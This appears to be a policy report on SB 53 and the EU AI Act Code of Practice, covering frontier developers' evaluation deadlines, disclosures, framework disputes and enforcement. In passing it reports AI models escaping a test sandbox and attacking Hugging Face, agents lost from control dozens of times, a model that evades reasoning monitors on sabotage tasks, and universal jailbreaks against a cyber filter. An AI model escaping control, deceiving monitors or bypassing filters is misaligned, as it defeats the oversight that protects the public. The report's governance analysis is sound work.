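Much of the Code sets minimum standards for testing. Every signatory must assess risks from chemical and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation, as well as biology, cyber and loss of control. Evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They must also be reproducible and include some open-ended testing. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model, so a company can't pass a hacking test by giving the model worse tools than a criminal would use.

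A signatory with a vague framework must still meet these standards, unlike a developer under SB 53. The standards are open to argument, though, because experts often disagree about which test is the best available.

The Code has looser requirements for what the results must show. A signatory sets its own risk levels and decides what counts as acceptable. The levels must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must justify these choices in its framework and its Model Report, but the Code sets no score that prevents a release. Two companies could get the same result on a biology test, make opposite decisions, and both comply if their reasons were good enough.

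Signatories must use qualified, independent outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues define independent evaluators as those who don't depend on the developer financially or operationally and who reach their conclusions free from its control. A developer that searches early and finds nobody suitable can proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. To show that it searched, it might keep a public call open for 20 business days. In the example, a developer that also gave the evaluators 20 business days would have to open the call by about July 7.

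The 20 days for testing are only an example of a period that suits most evaluations. Developers must give testers enough time to design, run, debug and analyse their tests. A developer that gave them eight days could argue that the method was familiar and quick to run, but it would have to describe in its Model Report the resources it gave them. The UK AI Security Institute's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 look very short by this standard.

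A signatory can also skip outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. This exemption seems sensible for a smaller version of a model the developer has already assessed. But a model that reached the market before the Code's publication can also serve as a reference, even though it may never have gone through the Code's full process.

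### Confidential filing and publication

Signatories must give the AI Office the full Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it, and the office must keep it confidential. The report can therefore include much more than a company would publish, such as sample answers from a biology test, which might help an attacker, or the developer's plans for the next six months, which would interest a competitor.

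The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check whether the report exists or arrived on time. If the developer in the example filed on October 15 without permission for a delay, customers and journalists would not notice. They might see a public summary, but the Code does not always require one and sets no date for it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list shows which models the rules cover, but not whether the AI Office has received a report on any of them.

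Detecting a late report therefore falls mainly to the AI Office or to an employee willing to speak up. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs worried about the office's capacity. In a statement released with the European Commission's final text, they said they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

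After each launch, the Commission could publish the model's name and version and the date it received the report. This would reveal no secrets, but it would let outsiders see whether the company had missed the deadline. They still wouldn't know whether the tests were good.

### Developers outside the Code, and older models

A provider that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta declined to sign. The Code's deadlines do not directly bind non-signatories, so they have no fixed duty to file a Model Report by launch day. The Commission still expects them to report what they have done instead, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's, and has warned that they may face more requests for information. They may therefore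 find it easier to work to similar dates.

*Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives models that reached the market before August 2, 2025, until August 2, 2027, to comply. The duties have applied to newer models from the start, although the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The later deadline may also cover some newer products, because the Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life. A company could argue that a product launched in 2026 qualifies for the extra time if the company built it by further training a base model it already had on the market in early 2025.

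The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Omnibus postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's updated text marks no changes to Articles 52 and 53.

One amendment removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that lawmakers did this because codes have limited legal effect and formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission can therefore no longer use formal approval to extend the Code's deadlines to companies that refuse to sign. A European technical standard could eventually replace the Code, and it would carry more legal weight, because the law presumes that a developer following such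 a standard complies with the duties it covers.

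## Have developers finished and disclosed their evaluations on time?

More than two years before California's law took effect, developers were already promising to test their models before release and publish their findings. Their record from those years gives a baseline for what they have done since. In 2026, OpenAI usually published a system card on the day it released a model. Most complaints against it now concern gaps in the card or promised safeguards that it may not have put in place.

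### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangers such as weapons and cyber capabilities, using both their own staff and outsiders, and to report publicly on capabilities and safety. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than anything then available, so it didn't cover a new model that only matched a rival's. In September 2023, the White House changed the text to compare new models with the company's own most advanced model instead.

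*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their conduct up to the end of 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point for each one that a company's own publications showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

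These scores probably understate what the companies did. A company that disclosed nothing got a zero, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep the security of its model weights private. The scores also don't measure punctuality, because none of the 30 indicators concerns dates. A company that published its safety results three months after a release could earn the same point as one that published them beforehand. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, since nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They suggested that, six months after making such a commitment, companies should publish an account of what they have done.

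The next round of promises did have a deadline. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and a few more companies joined later. METR later counted twelve developers with published frameworks, but one of them, xAI, had only a draft by February, so at most eleven of the twelve had finished theirs on time.

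xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. The company published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late. Under this version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts by itself, as coding agents do. xAI paid no penalty for missing the Seoul date, and publishing the framework did not stop it from making an exception almost at once.

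### Release dates and report dates

In the table below, a model counts as released on the first day outsiders could use it for ordinary work, even if the company called it a preview or an experiment. The gap is the time from that day to the publication of the first system card or model card with safety results.

Most of the dates for 2026 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Google dates for 2026 come from Gallagher. Starred rows use commonly reported dates, which readers should check against the companies' own pages before relying on them.

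| Model | Release | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI)* | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google)* | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| Llama 4 (Meta)* | April 5, 2025 | April 5, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI)* | April 14, 2025 | No system card | Missing |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic)* | May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | None |
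| Grok 4 (xAI)* | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI)* | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google) | February 12, 2026 | February 19, 2026, if the Gemini 3.1 Pro card covers it | 7 days |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | March 5, 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | No separate card found | Missing |
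| GPT-5.6 preview (OpenAI) | June 2026 | Before the wider release; day unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 2026; day unconfirmed | July 9, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.6 August update (OpenAI) | August 6, 2026 | August 6, 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | None |

Two of the gaps in 2025 are long only if previews count as releases. OpenAI first offered deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, only to customers on its most expensive plan. It published the card on the day it extended the product to cheaper plans. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental version in March and made it generally available in June. If the wider release is the deadline, OpenAI published on time and Google published two months early. But members of the public used both models for weeks before they could read a safety report,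 and a dangerous model could have caused harm in that time.

OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. This reasoning resembles the loophole in the July 2023 commitments. OpenAI's description of the model may have been fair, but only OpenAI was in a position to judge.

The Google case from 2026 also depends on how an update is classified. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Asked about this, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further tests confirming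 that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which seems plausible but is unconfirmed. If Google did run the further tests before February 12, it finished them on time but was late to disclose them.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale for tests of social effects such as unfair bias. Of the 1,493 results it covers that developers reported for their own models, 87% were reported at release and 13% later. The later reports tended to be more thorough, so developers may have to choose between a thin report at release and a good one afterwards. These percentages exclude tests that developers ran but never reported, and dangerous-capability tests may follow a different pattern.

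A gap of zero days also reveals little about when testing ended. The GPT-5.3-Codex card describes two campaigns in which testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a filter meant to block dangerous cyber requests. The campaigns ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and used earlier models, GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the newer model could change some results but thought a significant change unlikely. The testers found six universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably unlock forbidden answers. OpenAI tested the filter and disclosed these faults on time, but it decided that they need not delay the launch and left at least some of the repairs until after release.

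*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. It gives full credit only for a numerical estimate, such as a number of days.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote before SB 53. A High model might, for example, run a whole cyberattack by itself against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but could not rule it out.

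Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow this framework. The group read the framework as requiring additional safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, to guard against the model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

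OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous, and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). The model had not shown such autonomy, according to substitute tests and the judgement of OpenAI's experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

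Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's card contains evidence for both sides. Irregular, a security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI also admitted it had no robust test for this ability. It said its monitoring of internal use, which reviews the model's activity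 only afterwards, did not provide the protection that a formal safeguards report would need. If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, that admission comes close to admitting the breach.

OpenAI could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed the model had it and added safeguards against misuse. It also could not measure autonomy well, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason to leave safeguards out. This is the weakest part of its defence, even if the framework permitted it.

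In July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly put in place the safeguards for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

OpenAI published the card on time, on release day. Critics could make their accusation only because OpenAI had disclosed the disputed reading of the framework in the card, so counting allegations would be a poor way to judge which companies behave worst.

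### The missing risk tiers

The second dispute concerns a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The framework names four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three tiers of capability for each except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

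OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by not publishing the risk assessments its framework required. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards do not mention the tiers.

OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. It had rated all of these models under the Preparedness Framework, treating the GPT-5.6 family, for example, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity.

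The omission matters little for cyber risk because a reader who knows both documents can work out the missing tier. OpenAI defines tier 2 in almost the same words as High, and its description of tier 3 closely resembles the ability it reported for Astra.

Loss of control is the serious case because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it, as the Midas Project points out. The nearest category, AI self-improvement, covers only part of the risk. A model belongs in tier 2 for loss of control if it matches an expert human on complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside review of the system card, describes a model that can avoid incriminating itself in that reasoning and can evade OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. The card contains a good deal of evidence on whether this amounts to tier 2, but does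 not include OpenAI's conclusion.

The two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework follows SB 53's much lower thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone kill 300 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law but fall below the level of harm for which OpenAI designed its main ratings. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many smaller harms.

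Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one interprets its loose wording. It says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It promises to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but not a tier for each model. However, it also says that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If it did so for Astra, it should have included the result in the summary that SB 53 requires. Otherwise, it must argue that using the tiers was impracticable, even though it lists loss of control among the risks it currently estimates.

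The allegation is therefore fairly strong on loss of control and weak on manipulation, where OpenAI had said in advance that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it. The Astra card was on time, so any breach would be in what it left out. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by including a short table in each card. This case shows why the level of detail in frameworks matters, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list it among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

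### Scores for disclosure

Several groups have scored developers' disclosures, with very different results. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when xAI scored 14. The 2025 edition used different indicators and covered a different set of companies, so part of the fall may come from these changes.

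*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated xAI much more favourably than the Stanford index did, placing it with Anthropic and Microsoft at about 80%. It scored the documentation of 50 models under 23 headings, for less than $3 in total, and found that most providers fell below 60%. Much of the difference probably comes from what each project counts. The *Atlas* gives 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while the Stanford index gives far more room to subjects like data and labour, so the same documents can score well on one scale and badly on the other.

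The researchers also showed that inconsistent section names make comparison laborious. They counted 947 different section names across five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels. An automated scorer that searches for the wrong label may miss a test that the developer reported.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts grade companies on governance and planning as well as on testing. No company got more than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The grades are useful as a general judgement, but a regulator cannot use them to determine whether a particular report was late.

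All of these scores predate SB 53 or come from the weeks before it took effect, and there appears to be no comparable public scoring of the reports developers have published under the law. The nearest evidence comes from AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data that took effect at about the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), but the amount of useful information in them varied widely. Anthropic tried to cover every item the law specifies, whereas Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

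### Did the laws improve punctuality?

The table is weak evidence that developers published safety reports more promptly in 2026 than in 2025. Four of the seven releases from 2025 lacked a report on the day of release, compared with two of the six from 2026 whose dates are clear. If the thirteen outcomes were shuffled at random between the two years, a drop at least this large would appear about 38% of the time.

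The result also depends heavily on how releases are classified. If existing cards covered the Deep Think update and GPT-5.4 Pro, none of the six releases in 2026 was late, and chance would produce such a difference only about 5% of the time. But if the 2025 releases are treated as leniently, by measuring lateness from the wider release and accepting that GPT-4.1 needed no card, only Grok 4 was late that year and the improvement almost disappears.

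The selection of models also biases the table. Several 2025 releases are included because critics complained about them, which makes that year look worse, and most of the 2026 entries are from OpenAI. Even a complete list would cover only a handful of companies, each with one set of practices, so we would learn less from ten punctual releases by the same company than from ten by different companies.

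Few developers could serve as a control group for those the law covers, because the companies that build the most capable models sell them in both California and Europe. Smaller developers have lighter duties under SB 53, but they also have smaller staffs and usually weaker models, so differences between their reports and those of larger developers could have many causes.

The laws also overlap. CSIS found the same four measures, including safety frameworks and risk assessments, recurring across American and international rules. OpenAI wrote one framework for both California's SB 53 and the EU Code, so nobody can tell from the dates which of the two caused any improvement in its reports. The federal government may also have affected timing in 2026. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government had begun to control the launch of the most capable models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6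 as a preview first.

Over the same period, the models became more dangerous. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in cybersecurity seven months after its first High one. A company with a more dangerous model has more to report and more reason to be careful, regardless of the law. Rising capabilities can also increase the number of alleged violations. For example, the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex would not have arisen if the model had been too weak to reach the High threshold.

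Public pressure may also have influenced OpenAI, perhaps at least as much as a legal duty to publish on September 3. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after its models attacked Hugging Face. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment, partly to explain how one of its tests related to that incident. Journalists and outside researchers were paying close attention to the subject.

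A before-and-after comparison can still show whether reports now appear by release day and whether they contain items that earlier ones lacked. It can also disprove a claim that every company complies. It cannot isolate the effect of one law. It also cannot show whether staff finished their tests earlier, because companies seldom publish completion dates.

There is better evidence that the laws caused companies to write certain documents, because the companies say so. OpenAI says it developed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it fulfils its regulatory obligations. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it.

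These new documents may have made the companies' commitments clearer without making them stronger. Gallagher objects that Anthropic's legal framework is much thinner than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because the framework defines tiers of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. Anthropic could therefore keep its more demanding promises in a document it did not submit for legal compliance. In February 2026 it dropped the voluntary policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

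SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise little, which may have encouraged this separation, but competition had already been pushing them the same way for some time. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The pressure he describes came from the company's own voluntary rule, so it would probably have existed without SB 53.

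## How are the duties enforced, and what has enforcement achieved?

By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have fined a developer under SB 53 or the EU AI Act. California has sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, but under much older laws. The EU's AI Office has sent companies formal questions. Both efforts began in the second half of 2026, so it is too early to expect much evidence that developers have changed their conduct.

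### Penalties in California

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty. A large developer can face this penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A customer who notices a missing safety report can complain to the Attorney General.

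SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a developer releases a model without a report and publishes one 30 days later, the state could argue that each day was a separate violation, though a court might well find only one. The law also gives the Attorney General no express power to stop a release or take a model off sale.

### Employees who report violations

The people who run a test know when it ended, which outsiders can rarely see. SB 53 therefore bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who wins a retaliation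 case can recover legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biology tester who knows that the tests were unfinished at launch would probably qualify. An engineer on another team who sees the same logs might not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators, because they are not the developer's employees, even though they often know exactly how many days they had access to a model. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors as well as staff, but it works through the national laws of EU countries and may be of little use to someone in San Francisco.

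### The European Commission's powers

The Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over documents and other information. If that information is not enough to judge compliance, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach.

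A developer that misses a deadline in the Code of Practice does not automatically break the Act, because the Code is voluntary. Suppose a signatory launches a model on September 1, 2027, without filing its Model Report. The AI Office could demand the report the next day under Article 91. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that if the company refused, the Commission could fine it for the refusal alone. The Commission would not have to prove that the tests were late or inadequate.

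If the company instead sent a report showing that its biology tests ended on September 10, the Commission would have a harder case. It would have to argue that Article 55 itself required the company to finish the tests before release, which the article does not state expressly. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but it must first establish a breach of the Act.

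Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the Act does not require a developer to delay a launch while officials run their tests, so this power falls short of the market-access condition that some reformers want. Restriction and withdrawal are still serious threats, and SB 53 contains nothing like them.

According to Mondaq, companies that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act, and a well-supported complaint can also give officials grounds to open an inquiry. These companies may notice missing documentation first, since they need it for their own products.

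### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq dates them to August 29. August 24 is more likely to be right, because August 29 was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and has dealt directly with the office's supervision.

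Some of the requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received them, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that the recipients include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Other requests, about transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

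The office headed its letters "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. Model providers can be fined under Article 101 for failing to answer, as well as for a false or incomplete answer.

The companies do not appear to have published their answers, and the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, restriction or fine as a result. The questions may still have had some effect, because a company asked about outside evaluations has to establish who tested which model and put this in writing, knowing that the Commission can punish a false account. It is unknown whether the questions have led any company to start its tests earlier.

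### California's case against OpenAI

California's investigation of OpenAI followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal inquiry, then served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

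The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, misled the public about these precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

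The investigation has already led OpenAI to tell the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the disclosure suggests that officials can learn things about testing that a company has left out of its public reports.

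They have found it difficult to learn much more. According to the state, OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications about selected incidents. OpenAI may see the exchange differently. But if the state's account is accurate, the power to demand records was of limited use without a clear rule about which records OpenAI had to keep and hand over. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has since asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

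California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, including monitoring and secure test environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court found that each committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000.

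The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the state counted the company's deceptive communications one by one. Small penalties per violation can therefore add up to a large total when a company repeats a claim to many people.

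### Why the state relied on older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Civil Code's section on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, which is also the source of the $2,500 penalty. It does not cite SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices and so lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. However, the news reports on the two claims do not mention any allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53.

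The state's choice makes sense because the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it did not meet SB 53's definition of a reportable loss of control. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

KQED may have read the exclusion a little too broadly. The exclusion applies to a model that deceives its developer during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so Bonta could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. He would still have had to prove that the models deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which the older laws do not require.

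Bonta might have a better case under SB 53 if he relied on OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its own policies, but he would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its published framework, not just in an internal document. OpenAI would probably argue that the wording is ambiguous, as it did in response to the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

SB 53's ban on false statements is also harder to use, because it allows a good-faith defence. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public.

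The older laws also suit the state's aims because a judge in an unfair competition or nuisance case can order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek money. If Bonta wins, the court could impose monitoring requirements on OpenAI that the legislature did not include in SB 53. Those requirements would bind only OpenAI, though, and the judge would have to work out suitable testing standards from the evidence that two opposing sides present.

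The case therefore leaves SB 53's deadlines untested. A court might rule that OpenAI endangered the public and still not decide what a transparency report must contain or when a developer must finish its evaluations.

### What a two-week delay is worth

A simple model of deterrence compares what a company gains by missing a deadline with its expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × size of the fine

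Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the gain. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, which draws on the company's filing for a share listing, puts Anthropic's revenue at $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is about $1.8 billion every two weeks, or $1 million every 11 minutes. Delaying a new model would not cost Anthropic all of this, because customers would keep paying for its existing ones. If the new model would raise revenue by 10% from its first day, a two-week delay would cost about $180 million in sales.

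Some of those sales would have added costs. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. If the same share applied to the extra sales, the company would gain about $80 million by skipping two weeks of tests. This estimate could be too low, since some of the computing costs presumably went to training, or too high, since some customers would buy two weeks later anyway.

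If officials have a 30% chance of detecting the violation and a 50% chance of punishing it once they do, the combined chance of punishment is 15%. Both starting figures are guesses, and the 50% may be too high, since American officials went years without fining anyone for reporting drug-trial results late.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected penalty | Combined chance needed to outweigh an $80 million gain |
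|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $150,000 | Impossible, even at 100% |
| EU, 3% of 2025 turnover | $138 million | $21 million | 58% |
| EU, 3% of estimated 2026 turnover | $1.5 billion | $225 million | 5% |

The two EU rows differ because Anthropic is growing quickly. The cap depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which apparently means the year before the Commission's decision. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express. Its third-quarter revenue in 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to media reports, and if the fourth quarter matched that, the year's total would be about $50 billion. A violation in 2026 could therefore lead to a much larger fine if the Commission decided in 2027 rather than 2026.

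The table compares the gain with maximum fines, but the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence in which nobody was hurt. If it fined a company a tenth of the maximum, based on 2026 turnover, the combined chance would have to exceed 50% for the fine to outweigh the gain. The EU fine might deter a company of Anthropic's size from testing late, depending mostly on how likely the company thinks it is that it will be caught. California's fine would not deter such a company unless the state could prove many violations at once.

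The power to restrict a model may matter more than either fine. If EU customers brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, which is another guess, losing that market for a month would have cost it over $750 million in sales at the second quarter's rate. However, officials might hesitate to take away a model that European businesses depend on, and the company would know this.

### Whether other pressures deter more

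Defenders of light penalties can reasonably argue that bad publicity, lawsuits, nervous investors and employees who speak to the press matter more than a $1 million fine. SB 53 may then work mainly by putting a company's promises in writing, so that breaking them causes a scandal.

OpenAI's conduct after the July attack provides some support. It disclosed the incident voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, as Constantin reports. OpenAI had also announced stronger safeguards before Bonta sued. No fine prompted these changes, though by then the company had good reason to expect legal action.

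But publicity worked in this case partly because an angry victim, Hugging Face, had announced the breach before OpenAI explained its part in it, so OpenAI could not easily have kept quiet. The state's investigation revealed the number of other incidents. If a developer finishes its biology tests two weeks late and no one is harmed, there is no victim to expose it, and its reputation suffers only if an employee discloses the delay or an official asks about it.

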